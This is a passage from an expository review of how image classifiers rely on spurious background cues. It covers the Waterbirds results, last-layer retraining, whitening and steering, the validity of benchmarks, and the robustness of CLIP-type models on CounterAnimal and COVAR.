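It is less certain how much of the fall in accuracy the background explains. A caption containing "dog" does not confirm that the dog is a corgi, and Stable Diffusion may draw less typical corgis in a jungle than in a desert. Some of the test dogs could therefore be harder to recognise than the training dogs on any background. To separate the two effects, one could train a second network on the same number of pictures, with every breed equally common in every place, as Murali and colleagues did with cows and birds. The networks' earlier training on ImageNet also complicates the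 comparison, because ImageNet has more than a hundred classes of dog and the networks could distinguish many breeds before they trained on Spawrious.

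## Having learned the animal and relying on it

When a network classifies a dachshund in snow as a labrador, the background has determined its answer. The mistake alone doesn't show whether the network can't distinguish the two breeds, or can but gives the snow more weight.

An image network such as ResNet-50 turns a picture into a list of 2,048 numbers, its *representation*. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If the network fails on mismatched pictures, its representation may not distinguish the animals. Alternatively, the representation may distinguish them, but the last layer gives that information almost no weight. Or the last layer may use both animal and background, and the background outweighs the animal when they conflict. A failed test doesn't show which explanation is right, though people often take it as evidence that the network never learned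 the animal. If the representation does distinguish the animals, new weights in the last layer could fix the failure.

### One representation, three last layers

Suppose the representation has only two numbers. The animal number is positive for cows and negative for camels, and it is farther from zero when the animal is clearer. The background number is 1 for grass, −1 for sand and 0 for plain grey. The network outputs "cow" if the weighted sum of the two numbers is positive. The last three columns of the table give this sum for three last layers, each with its own weights for animal and background.

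| Picture | Animal number | Background number | Weights 0.1 and 1 | Weights 1 and 1.5 | Weights 1 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 1 | 1 | 1.1, "cow" | 2.5, "cow" | 1.2, "cow" |
| Cow on sand | 1 | −1 | −0.9, "camel" | −0.5, "camel" | 0.8, "cow" |
| Very clear cow on sand | 2 | −1 | −0.8, "camel" | 0.5, "cow" | 1.8, "cow" |
| Cow on plain grey | 1 | 0 | 0.1, "cow" | 1, "cow" | 1, "cow" |

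Changing the last layer's weights changes the network's answers but not its representation. With a weight of 0.1 on the animal and 1 on the background, the animal barely affects the answer. With weights of 1 and 1.5, both affect it, and a clear enough cow outweighs the sand. If the representation had no number for the animal, a cow on sand and a camel on sand would give the last layer the same input, and no weights could separate them.

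### Retraining the last layer on Waterbirds

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) replaced only the last layer. Their procedure, *deep feature reweighting*, has four steps on Waterbirds.

1. Train a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way on the usual training set, with its match rate of 95%.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
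3. Take the validation set, about 1,200 pictures with half of each class on each background. Keep every picture from the smallest group and the same number from each of the other three.
4. Fit a new linear classifier to the frozen network's representations of these pictures, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Repeat this for ten random selections and average the weights.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, above the 91.4% that group DRO reaches with group labels for the whole training set. Average accuracy, weighted by the training mix, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

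There were too few balanced pictures to teach the network to recognise birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained all the layers from scratch on these pictures, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%. The new last layer must therefore have mostly used features that the frozen layers had already learned.

In another experiment, they left the last layer unchanged and replaced the backgrounds in the test pictures with plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent.

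| Training pictures | Test birds on land and water | Test birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Match rate 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Match rate 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

All four networks recognised the birds about equally well in pictures without scenery. A network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, as in the two-number example. The network trained at a match rate of 95% resembles the one with weights of 1 and 1.5. It was right on nearly three quarters of the pictures even in its worst group, so the bird often outweighed a misleading background.

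The network in the last row had trained on Waterbirds birds without any scenery, so it could not have learned a link between birds and backgrounds from them. It still scored only 75.2% on the ordinary test, about the same as the network trained at a 95% match rate. Unfamiliar scenery can evidently lower accuracy by itself, so low worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that a network learned such a link.

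Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task and trained networks to name the background. At a 95% match rate between bird and background, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% with the birds present and 93.1% with the birds removed. Birds misled the background classifier about as much as backgrounds had misled the bird classifier. This is evidence against a general preference for backgrounds, at least in networks pretrained on ImageNet.

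### Ordinary and group-robust training compared

If retraining the last layer shows how much information about the bird a representation contains, we can also use it to compare training methods. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) did this on six datasets in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. On Waterbirds, they obtained these worst-group accuracies, in per cent.

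| Training method | Before retraining the last layer | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 68.8 | 91.1 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 90.6 | 90.0 |

Retraining the last layer removed Group DRO's 22-point lead. On all six datasets, the group-robust methods were then at most one or two points better than ERM. Their advantage therefore seems to come mainly from better last-layer weights, not better features. Group DRO's accuracy often fell late in training, but retraining the last layer restored it, so the information about the bird had not been lost.

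The choice of network and its earlier training mattered more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on Waterbirds, and those with higher accuracy on data like the training data tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after retraining. A large ConvNeXt pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet reached 97.2% worst-group accuracy with only ERM and a new last layer.

A similar argument applies to tests on new environments. In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on pictures from several sources, froze its features and fitted a new linear classifier. They also let this classifier train on labelled pictures from the test source, which they call "cheating" because the benchmarks forbid it. For comparison, they trained a whole network with the same access to the test source.

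The linear classifier was 10 to 15 points more accurate than the best existing methods. Its accuracy was usually close to that of a whole network trained on the test source, though about five points lower on a few sources. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that ERM may already learn good enough features, and that the harder problem is finding weights that work in a new place. They also found that several methods that had done poorly at training whole networks often beat ERM when used only to fit a classifier to frozen features.

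The researchers found suitable weights using the answers from the test source, so this result shows that such weights exist but not how to find them beforehand. Rosenfeld and colleagues also point out that a set of features can be sufficient without corresponding to anything a person would call "the animal".

### Where the animal feature came from

Earlier training on ImageNet may have supplied the features in most of these experiments, and it largely did for Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted only a last layer to the balanced pictures, without training the features on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when the features had also been trained on Waterbirds. For a large ConvNeXt, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main measure of how well a method learns features.

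The objection is weaker on the benchmarks that Rosenfeld and colleagues used. There, a linear classifier using features from pretraining alone did not reliably do well, even with access to the test source, so ERM on the training sources had improved the features.

Training networks from random starting weights answers the question more directly. The table shows the worst-group accuracies, in per cent, that Kirichenko and colleagues measured. In CelebA, a much larger collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is the person's sex. The coloured digits have five classes, each with its own usual colour.

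| Data, no pretraining | Before retraining the last layer | After |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, match rate 95% | 6.9 | 53.9 |
| CelebA hair colour | 39.8 | 85.0 |
| Coloured digits, match rate 95% | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| Coloured digits, match rate 99.5% | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| Coloured digits, match rate 100% | 0.0 | 77.3 |

On Waterbirds, the network trained from scratch did barely better than guessing, so its features were poor. The cause may be the small training set rather than the background, because 4,795 pictures are very few for learning to recognise birds. On hair colour and digits, ordinary training did produce usable features, even where the original network got every picture in its worst group wrong.

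The last row needs more caution, because a linear classifier can sometimes detect a simple shape using the features of a network whose training did not require it to learn that shape. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on images like those of Shah and colleagues, which place a handwritten zero or one above a second picture. They trained a network to classify the upper digit alone, then fitted a new last layer to classify the lower picture. Its accuracy was 92.5% for other digits and 92.1% for clothing, but only 61.4% for cars and trucks.

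When the upper and lower pictures matched 95% or 99% of the time, networks trained on both halves did better than this baseline and came close to networks trained without the distracting digit. When the pictures always matched, the results for clothing and for cars and trucks were no better than the baseline. But one exception in a hundred was enough for the harder feature to enter the representation. For cows and camels, this suggests that a few cows on sand may be enough for a network to learn something about cows, provided it has enough pictures overall.

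### Reading a feature out and relying on it

Retraining the last layer shows that the representation contains information about the animal. It doesn't show that the original network used that information, or that the retrained network has stopped using the background. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the procedure and examined how much the retrained network still relied on spurious features.

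After ordinary training on Waterbirds, the classifier was 23.7 percentage points less accurate on waterbirds shown against land than on those shown against water. Retraining its last layer reduced this gap to 2.5 points. For landbirds, the gap between the two backgrounds fell from 13.1 to 4.2 points.

The same paper's medical example is less encouraging. In a collection of skin photographs, coloured patches appear beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. The researchers pasted patches into some of the malignant validation and test pictures to fill the missing group of malignant lesions with patches. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

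| Group | Ordinary training | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Accuracy rose by 21 points on malignant lesions without a patch but fell by nearly 17 on benign lesions without a patch, so the average over these two groups rose by only about two points. On pictures without patches, the new last layer mostly made the classifier more likely to label a lesion malignant, and did not make it much better at telling the lesions apart.

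Heat maps suggested why the patches might still have some influence after retraining. Le and colleagues found that some numbers in the representation responded only to patches, and retraining had set their weights to zero. Others responded only to the lesion. A third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. No single weight is right for such a number, because the last layer can only keep or discard both responses together. This evidence comes from a small selection of pictures, and the researchers acknowledge that the heat maps may be inaccurate.

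A representation can also favour the wrong feature too strongly for a new last layer to correct. Networks trained on ImageNet often classify an object by its texture when its texture and shape conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of one such network on pictures with altered textures, which raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such pictures gave a share of 81.4%.

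### Finding the weights without counterexamples

Deep feature reweighting requires pictures of cows on sand and camels on grass, and someone has to label which pictures those are. They can come from the original training set. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues reached 90.2% by retraining on balanced selections from the original training set, whose smallest group has only 56 pictures.

A later paper led by Tyler LaBonte seemed to remove this requirement. It reported that retraining the last layer on held-out pictures improved worst-group accuracy even when those pictures were as skewed as the training set, and called this a "free lunch". The claim has not held up well. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found no improvement over ERM when the held-out set had the same mix of groups as the training set, but large gains when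 the mix was better.

Two methods that do not need group labels turned out to balance the groups indirectly. One of them, automatic feature reweighting, gives more weight to held-out pictures whose correct label received a low probability from the original network. In a skewed dataset, many of these will be the mismatched pictures. Hill and colleagues had first suspected a different cause, that a network's representations of its training pictures shrink towards their class average and so distort the original last layer, but their measurements did not support this.

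 A more promising route without labels changes the scale of the representation. A linear classifier trained with a penalty on large weights prefers features that vary a lot, as Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. If a feature has variance λ, contributing an amount v to the score takes a weight of v/√λ, and the penalty on that weight is proportional to

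v²/λ.

A background feature with four times the variance of the animal feature needs only a quarter of the squared weight to have the same effect on the classifier's output. *Whitening* removes this advantage by rescaling the representation so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated.

On Waterbirds, whitening the same frozen features before fitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points without background labels. Scaling each feature separately did not help, and whitening beat it by 23.6 points. Whitening also improved the hair-colour task but made no significant difference on a sentence-pair task. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the high-variance features are the spurious ones, and a close-up of a cow could easily reverse that. Whitening should also help on the scrambled ten-number dataset, because it can undo differences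 in scale even after a rotation has mixed the inputs.

### Invariant answers without an invariant representation

A classifier that passes the test may still represent the background. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to predict the background from features learned by ordinary training on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was about 91%, close to the accuracy for predicting the bird. Training on Waterbirds did not consistently make the background easier or harder to predict from the features. The retrained network's resistance to backgrounds therefore lies in its last layer, and anyone who reuses the representation with another last layer may bring the shortcut back. The retrained last layer may also keep some of the shortcut, as did the earlier classifier that passed a reversed test with a background weight of 0.9.

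*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* describes a way to change the representation itself. The researchers pasted objects onto random backgrounds and compared the representation of each combined picture with the sum of the object's and background's separate representations. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, averaged 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with 0.72 for a similar network trained on ImageNet labels. Part of this similarity may arise because such models represent all natural pictures somewhat similarly.

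If a network's features for a picture are roughly the sum of an object part and a background part, averaging them for one bird over many backgrounds should leave the bird part plus an average background that carries no information about the bird's class. The method trains the network to produce this average for the same bird on any background. When every bird in the later Waterbirds training appeared on its matching background, a linear classifier on the treated CLIP features had a worst-group accuracy of 91.8%, compared with 24.5% on the untreated features. A control network trained on the same pasted pictures with ordinary class labels reached 71.4%, so the extra pictures explain much of the gain but not all of it.

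The benefit carried over to natural photographs of birds in CounterAnimal, where worst-group accuracy rose by more than ten points. Replacing the averaged targets with an arbitrary one for each class still gave 90.2% on pasted pictures but only 11.7% on a real-world test. Suppressing the background is evidently not enough if the training also destroys what the network had learned about animals. The method deliberately gives up some ability to recognise backgrounds, which would be a disadvantage in identifying fungi that grow on only one kind of wood, since the wood is a useful clue to the species.

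A cheaper approach, *steering*, leaves the network unchanged and removes a direction from each representation as the network runs. If h is the representation and v a direction of length 1 that stands for the background, the steered representation is

h − (v · h)v.

In the two-number example, the correct direction is (0, 1). Removing it turns a cow on sand, (1, −1), into a cow on plain grey, (1, 0). But estimating the direction from pictures in which animals and backgrounds usually match may give a mixture of the two, such as (0.6, 0.8). Removing that from a camel on sand, (−1, −1), leaves (−0.16, 0.12). With weights of 1 and 1.5, the total changes from −2.5 to 0.02, so the classifier's answer changes from "camel", which was correct, to "cow".

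*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of harm for 16 ways of finding a direction, using representations from CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. *Collateral damage* is the accuracy lost on pictures that never had the unwanted feature. *Steering disparity* is the share of the feature's harm to accuracy that remains after steering to remove the feature. It is 0 if steering restores all the lost accuracy, 1 if it restores none, and above 1 if it lowers accuracy further.

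On photographs of faces, where the task was to classify sex, collateral damage varied greatly with how the directions to remove were chosen. With DINOv2, removing the directions found by a linear support vector machine (SVM) caused an average loss of 0.02 points. The loss was 15.3 points with a simpler choice of direction, the difference between the average representations with and without the feature. On skin photographs, the losses were 1.6 and 9.0 points, respectively.

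Measuring disparity requires the same picture with and without the feature, so the researchers added watermarks or noise to ImageNet pictures. The table gives results for SigLIP with one of the watermark tests and one type of noise. Detection is the F1 score for recognising the feature from the direction, where 1 is perfect.

| How the direction was found | Watermark, detection | Watermark, disparity | Noise, detection | Noise, disparity |
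|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.89 | 0.39 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Difference of averages | 0.88 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| Main direction of paired differences | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 1.6 |

Removing the direction that detected the watermark least accurately helped the most. Two directions detected the noise perfectly, but removing them recovered almost nothing. A direction can therefore detect the background without being the one through which the background affects the answer.

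In these tests, simple linear classifiers read such features as well as more flexible nonlinear ones, but good detection did not lead to good removal. There is still little evidence on backgrounds in particular. Zaigrajew and colleagues classed Waterbirds as low-quality data for this purpose and kept its results out of their main comparison, because its land and water directions are nearly opposite. Removing one also removes the other, and every picture contains one of the two, so there are no pictures without either on which to measure the damage from removal.

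## Whether a benchmark score predicts behaviour elsewhere

Waterbirds is poor data for measuring the damage from steering, but it is still the usual test of worst-group accuracy. Because a dataset can suit one purpose and not another, a benchmark needs evidence of *construct validity*, meaning that its score measures what its name suggests. One way to check this is to see whether different tests of the same thing agree.

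Classifiers that make mistakes on a benchmark of the cows-and-camels type generally also make mistakes on other photographs with unusual backgrounds, although the backgrounds usually cause a smaller share of those mistakes than the scores imply. However, the training method with the best benchmark score is often not the best choice for a new problem.

### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

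*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) began with results that another team had published a year earlier. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer, had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and the second lowest on NICO++, the collection of photographs sorted by context. Across all the methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated. The scores had a standard deviation of about six points on each benchmark, so the methods were not all clustered near the top.

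Bell and colleagues then examined 22 methods on eight established benchmarks, and their results include the coloured digits as a ninth. They set three conditions for a valid benchmark. Ordinary training (ERM) must do clearly worse on some groups of pictures than on others. Different methods must get different scores. Benchmarks that pose a similar difficulty must rank the methods similarly, a property called convergent validity.

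To decide which benchmarks are similar, they needed to know how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious link. The match rate alone does not show this. A network that receives only shades of grey has no trouble with coloured digits, however closely colour follows the label. It also matters how easily a network can recognise the background, and how easily it can recognise the animal. Bell and colleagues therefore trained two networks of the same design, one by ERM and one that gives each picture a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. They compared the two on the worst group in the test set:

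K = log (probability of the correct labels under the reweighted network ÷ probability under the ERM network).

A large K means reweighting helps a great deal, so the link must have caused much of the difficulty. On altered versions of Waterbirds, K rose when the researchers increased the match rate or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds.

The table gives some of the results. The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points, and the last column shows how strongly agreement with other benchmarks declines as the difference in K grows.

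| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups under ERM | Spread between methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA hair colour | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds (Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes) | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| Coloured digits | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Animals or plants, from Asia or Europe | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
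| ImageNet-9 | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

ImageNet-9 fails all three conditions. MultiNLI fails the third, as does the animals-or-plants task, which Bell and colleagues built as a control without a usable shortcut. The result for ImageNet-9 applies to its use for ranking methods by worst-group accuracy and does not affect the background gap that Xiao and colleagues measured by placing the same objects on two kinds of background.

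NICO++ has a K of −0.47, so reweighting made the worst group slightly harder to classify. This makes its disagreement with Waterbirds less surprising, because backgrounds are not the main difficulty in NICO++ as the benchmark uses it. Murali and colleagues took their cows and birds from NICO++, but they built a strong link between animal and background into their training set.

Waterbirds meets all three conditions. However, its convergent validity is probably partly due to its agreement with Citybirds, which contains the same cut-out birds, and two tests with the same flaw tend to agree.

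For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues suggest computing K and choosing the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. In their trials, this gave the best or joint best result on five of eight datasets, but the gains were about two points at most. On MetaShift, a set of cats and dogs photographed indoors and outdoors, the method chosen this way scored 72.3%, while sampling images from all groups equally often scored 80.0%. This kind of resampling was among the few methods that did consistently well across benchmarks, along with reweighting and group DRO.

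### Ordinary training on the standard tests

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in 2020 that well-tuned ERM is hard to beat, which raised a related doubt about tests that use pictures from a new source. Their benchmark suite, DomainBed, ran 14 methods on seven image datasets under the same conditions. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed showed that the gains in earlier papers came largely from inconsistent evaluation.

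Either the specialised methods do not work, or most of these datasets contain little of the problem the methods are meant to solve. Lynch and colleagues support the second explanation, noting that only the coloured digits, among the DomainBed datasets, have a deliberate link between environment and label. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tested the specialised methods on clinical data with artificial links. These methods beat ERM by a significant margin only when the link was so strong that ERM did worse than chance once the link was reversed. Even then, they did much worse than ERM trained on data without the link.

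*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* suggests why remedies that work on Waterbirds or coloured digits may not work on DomainBed. In the first two, the spurious signal is simple and varies widely between groups, which suits methods that compare groups or averages. In DomainBed, the differences are subtler and involve many features at once. Even on coloured digits, the size of a remedy's advantage can vary. In the paper's own version of that test, IRM was 3 points more accurate than ERM with 500 training images and 1 point more accurate with 2,000. Both leads are about the size of the variation between runs. Arjovsky and colleagues reported a lead of about 50 points in their version.

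More recent work examines whether the standard benchmarks contain harmful spurious links. On many of them, models that are more accurate on data like the training data are also more accurate on the new data, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. If shortcuts did much harm, models that rely on them should do better on the first kind of data and worse on the second. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derived conditions under which a change in the data reveals a model's reliance on spurious features. Under these conditions, the pattern disappears. They audited leading datasets and found that most still show it, which suggests that these datasets cannot test robustness to spurious links. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* explains this work with cows on pasture and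 camels on sand. That example tests for shortcuts because the link between animal and background breaks in the new data, but most of the audited benchmarks seem to lack such a break.

An average score can also hide the harm from relying on backgrounds, for example when 900 of 1,000 test pictures show an animal on its usual background and 100 do not.

| | Usual background | Unusual background | All 1,000 pictures |
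|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% | 78% |
| Model B | 90% | 40% | 85% |

Model B is more accurate on the whole test, and would also be more accurate on training data with the same backgrounds, so the two models lie on a rising line. Yet B is much worse on the pictures that matter here. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, including Sara Beery, who led the 2018 camera-trap study, used a method called OODSelect to search widely used benchmarks for such subsets. They found coherent groups of pictures where the accuracy-on-the-line pattern does not hold.

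A search for pictures that break a pattern will nearly always find some, so it matters whether the same pictures break it for other models. Li (2026) notes in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* that they do. Some standard benchmarks may therefore contain harmful links that their overall scores do not show.

### Choosing settings without labelled backgrounds

A method's rank also depends on how researchers choose its settings. Bell and colleagues chose the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation pictures, a common practice on these benchmarks. This requires a background label for each of those pictures and enough pictures in the smallest group. People with a new problem often have neither, and may not know that the background is a shortcut.

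The balanced Waterbirds validation set has about 1,200 pictures, and about 130 of them show waterbirds on land, the smallest group. If a model's true accuracy on that group is 70%, its measured accuracy will typically be off by about 4 points. With the training set's mix of groups, only about 14 of the 1,200 pictures would show waterbirds on land, and the typical error would be about 12 points. Suppose someone then tried 20 settings, all with a true accuracy of 70% and with independent errors. The best would be expected to score about 91% on those 14 pictures by luck, so choosing between settings by that score would be close to random.

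Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested methods under similar conditions, with little data and very strong spurious links that were also present in the validation data. They conclude that the shortage of pictures from small groups makes the choice of settings unreliable. They ran the methods that need group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, a program that sorts heat maps of a network's decisions into clusters. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or the groups very unequal.

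In these tests, methods that use explanations of a network's decisions generally did better than group DRO and deep feature reweighting. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds slightly altered pictures to the training set to break the spurious link. Bender helped to develop this method, so a comparison by other researchers would be useful. Delzer and Bender also applied group DRO to a network that had already learned the shortcut, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had used it from the start of training. Even so, the results are further evidence that a method's rank on Waterbirds, which has a balanced validation set, may not hold where counterexamples are scarce.

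### Web-trained models and uncommon backgrounds

CLIP and similar models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned web pictures, which must include many of cows on beaches. If classifiers failed on such pictures only because their training data lacked them, these models should have little trouble.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, tested this with CounterAnimal, a set of natural photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. They removed unclear photographs, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and kept the kinds of animal for which one CLIP model's accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each kind, photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate formed the "easy" group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate formed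 the "hard" group. CounterAnimal covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. For polar bears, the model's accuracy was 97.6% on snow and 70.9% on grass.

The table gives accuracies in per cent when models choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. ViT stands for vision transformer, a common type of network, and B, L and H denote increasing model sizes.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
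|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to select the photographs | 400 million web pictures | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's web pictures | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's web pictures | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 5 billion filtered web pictures | 88.6 | 79.1 | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

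All the models do worse on the hard photographs, including models that weren't used to select them, so the difficulty is not specific to one network. The 30-point drop in the first row is inflated because the researchers used that model's mistakes to choose the groups. Larger CLIP models and more carefully filtered data reduced the drop, but more data alone hardly did. For one model size, increasing the data from 400 million to 2 billion pictures reduced the drop only from 20.9 to 20.0 points.

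Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that these backgrounds have limited influence on ImageNet models. The table only partly supports this, since ResNet-50 loses as much accuracy as OpenAI's larger CLIP model. *From What to How* (2025) found the opposite ranking on another test, where CLIP was more robust to spurious links than linear classifiers. That test included 50 misleading features already known from ImageNet, whereas CounterAnimal comes from the errors of a CLIP model and so will tend to make CLIP models look worse.

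It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from the backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that backgrounds cannot be the only cause. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) used heat maps of the image regions behind each answer to examine a CLIP model's errors on CounterAnimal. The model was wrong on 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the researchers traced only 6.2% and 7.3% of these errors to the background. By that count, the background caused errors on about 2.0% of easy photographs and 3.4% of hard ones, which explains about a tenth of the difference between the groups. In most of the other errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. Flamingos also tended to stand in different poses in the two groups.

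Heat maps probably understate the influence of backgrounds. A heat map centred on a jaguar shows that the model used the animal, but if the decision was close, the background may still have led the model to choose "cheetah".

### Arabian camels and 32 other classes

Agarwal and colleagues also built COVAR, a benchmark that controls backgrounds more closely. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including the Arabian camel, and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track and a kitchen. This produced 33,000 pictures. Averaged over the classes, a CLIP model was 23.8 points less accurate on these pictures than on the originals. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others.

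The comparison is between original and edited pictures, so any damage from editing can affect the result. In the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter*, people rated how well the editing had preserved the main object at an average of 4.86 out of 5. That is reassuring, but small changes that people overlook can still affect a network. According to the heat maps, the background caused 15.6% of the errors, more than twice the share on CounterAnimal.

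Agarwal and colleagues then tested 18 CLIP-type models, whose accuracies on the edited backgrounds ranged from 47.9% to 65.2%. Shrinking the object lowered the best model's accuracy from 65.2% to 39.3% and raised the share of errors due to the background to about 30% for many models and 51% for one. Fatima and colleagues had found the same interaction between size and background in a ResNet-50, so the interaction is not limited to one architecture or one way of making the pictures.

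A web-trained model may have learned the right features and still give the wrong answer. In another test, *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) tested CLIP on telling spiders from crabs. CLIP's accuracy on spiders against a beach was about 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing, although the paper concludes that CLIP had learned stable features of the objects as well as shortcuts.

Multimodal assistants, which answer questions about pictures in words, have similar trouble. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested two early ones on CounterAnimal, giving them 20 easily confused answers to choose from. MiniGPT4 scored 48.0% on easy photographs and 39.7% on hard ones, and LLaVA scored 40.1% and 30.1%. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used multiple-choice questions built around spurious links, with one correct answer and three that the misleading features suggest. The best model scored 37.9%, compared with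 25% for guessing. Because the questions target known weaknesses, this score does not measure how often such links mislead an assistant on ordinary pictures. It is also a poor estimate of how the assistants of late 2026 would do, since they are far more capable than those of mid-2025.

For web-trained models, it is hard even to define "elsewhere". In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) warn that web-scale training sets are so varied that they may already include the test conditions. A model may then score well because it has seen many cows on beaches, which would not show that it can recognise a cow in a setting it has never seen. For most users, good performance in settings covered by the training data may be enough.

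### A hard pairing that stays hard

Benchmarks such as CounterAnimal use particular models to choose difficult backgrounds. Li's study, published in November 2026, tested whether backgrounds chosen this way are still difficult for other models and in other photographs. Li cut out objects of eight kinds (car, bus, dog, truck, cat, airplane, horse and train) and pasted them onto eight kinds of background. A *pairing* gives each kind of object a different kind of background, so there are 40,320 possible pairings.

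Li divided 40 ImageNet classifiers into two halves of similar overall accuracy, used one half to find the hardest pairing, and tested the other half on objects from new photographs, in that pairing and in 200 random ones. To allow for the effect of pasting, Li also pasted each object back into its own surroundings and excluded classifiers whose accuracy changed by more than one percentage point. The remaining 14 classifiers averaged 50.3% accuracy on the random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one, a drop of 6.6 points (uncertainty range 4.2 to 8.8).

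A few combinations accounted for most of the difficulty. The table shows by how many points some backgrounds changed the accuracy of the first half of the classifiers, compared with the same objects on plain grey.

| Object | Sky | Grass | Sea | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −2.1 |
| Horse | −3.5 | −9.0 | −8.6 | −13.8 |
| Cat | −6.2 | −23.9 | −23.7 | −13.5 |
| Truck | −0.5 | −18.9 | −21.4 | −6.5 |
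| Airplane | −5.5 | −44.1 | −36.5 | −51.3 |

In the hardest pairing, airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea accounted for most of the drop. Without these objects and backgrounds, the hardest remaining pairing lowered accuracy by only about 3 points on new photographs. An average drop is therefore a poor guide to the drop for any particular animal. The same was true of COVAR, and *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) had found something similar among 89 models, where the classes most harmed by missing cues in one model tended to be the most harmed in others, with an average correlation of 0.69.

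A background can be hard for a classifier without being unusual. In the collection that supplied Li's photographs, only 2% of truck pictures contain the sea, but 37% of airplane pictures contain a building. Trucks on the sea fit the cows-and-camels explanation, in which a model fails because it has rarely seen the combination. Airplanes with buildings are too common to fit that explanation, and may be hard to make out against walls and windows. A benchmark that selects backgrounds by accuracy alone will mix rare combinations with objects that are hard to see.

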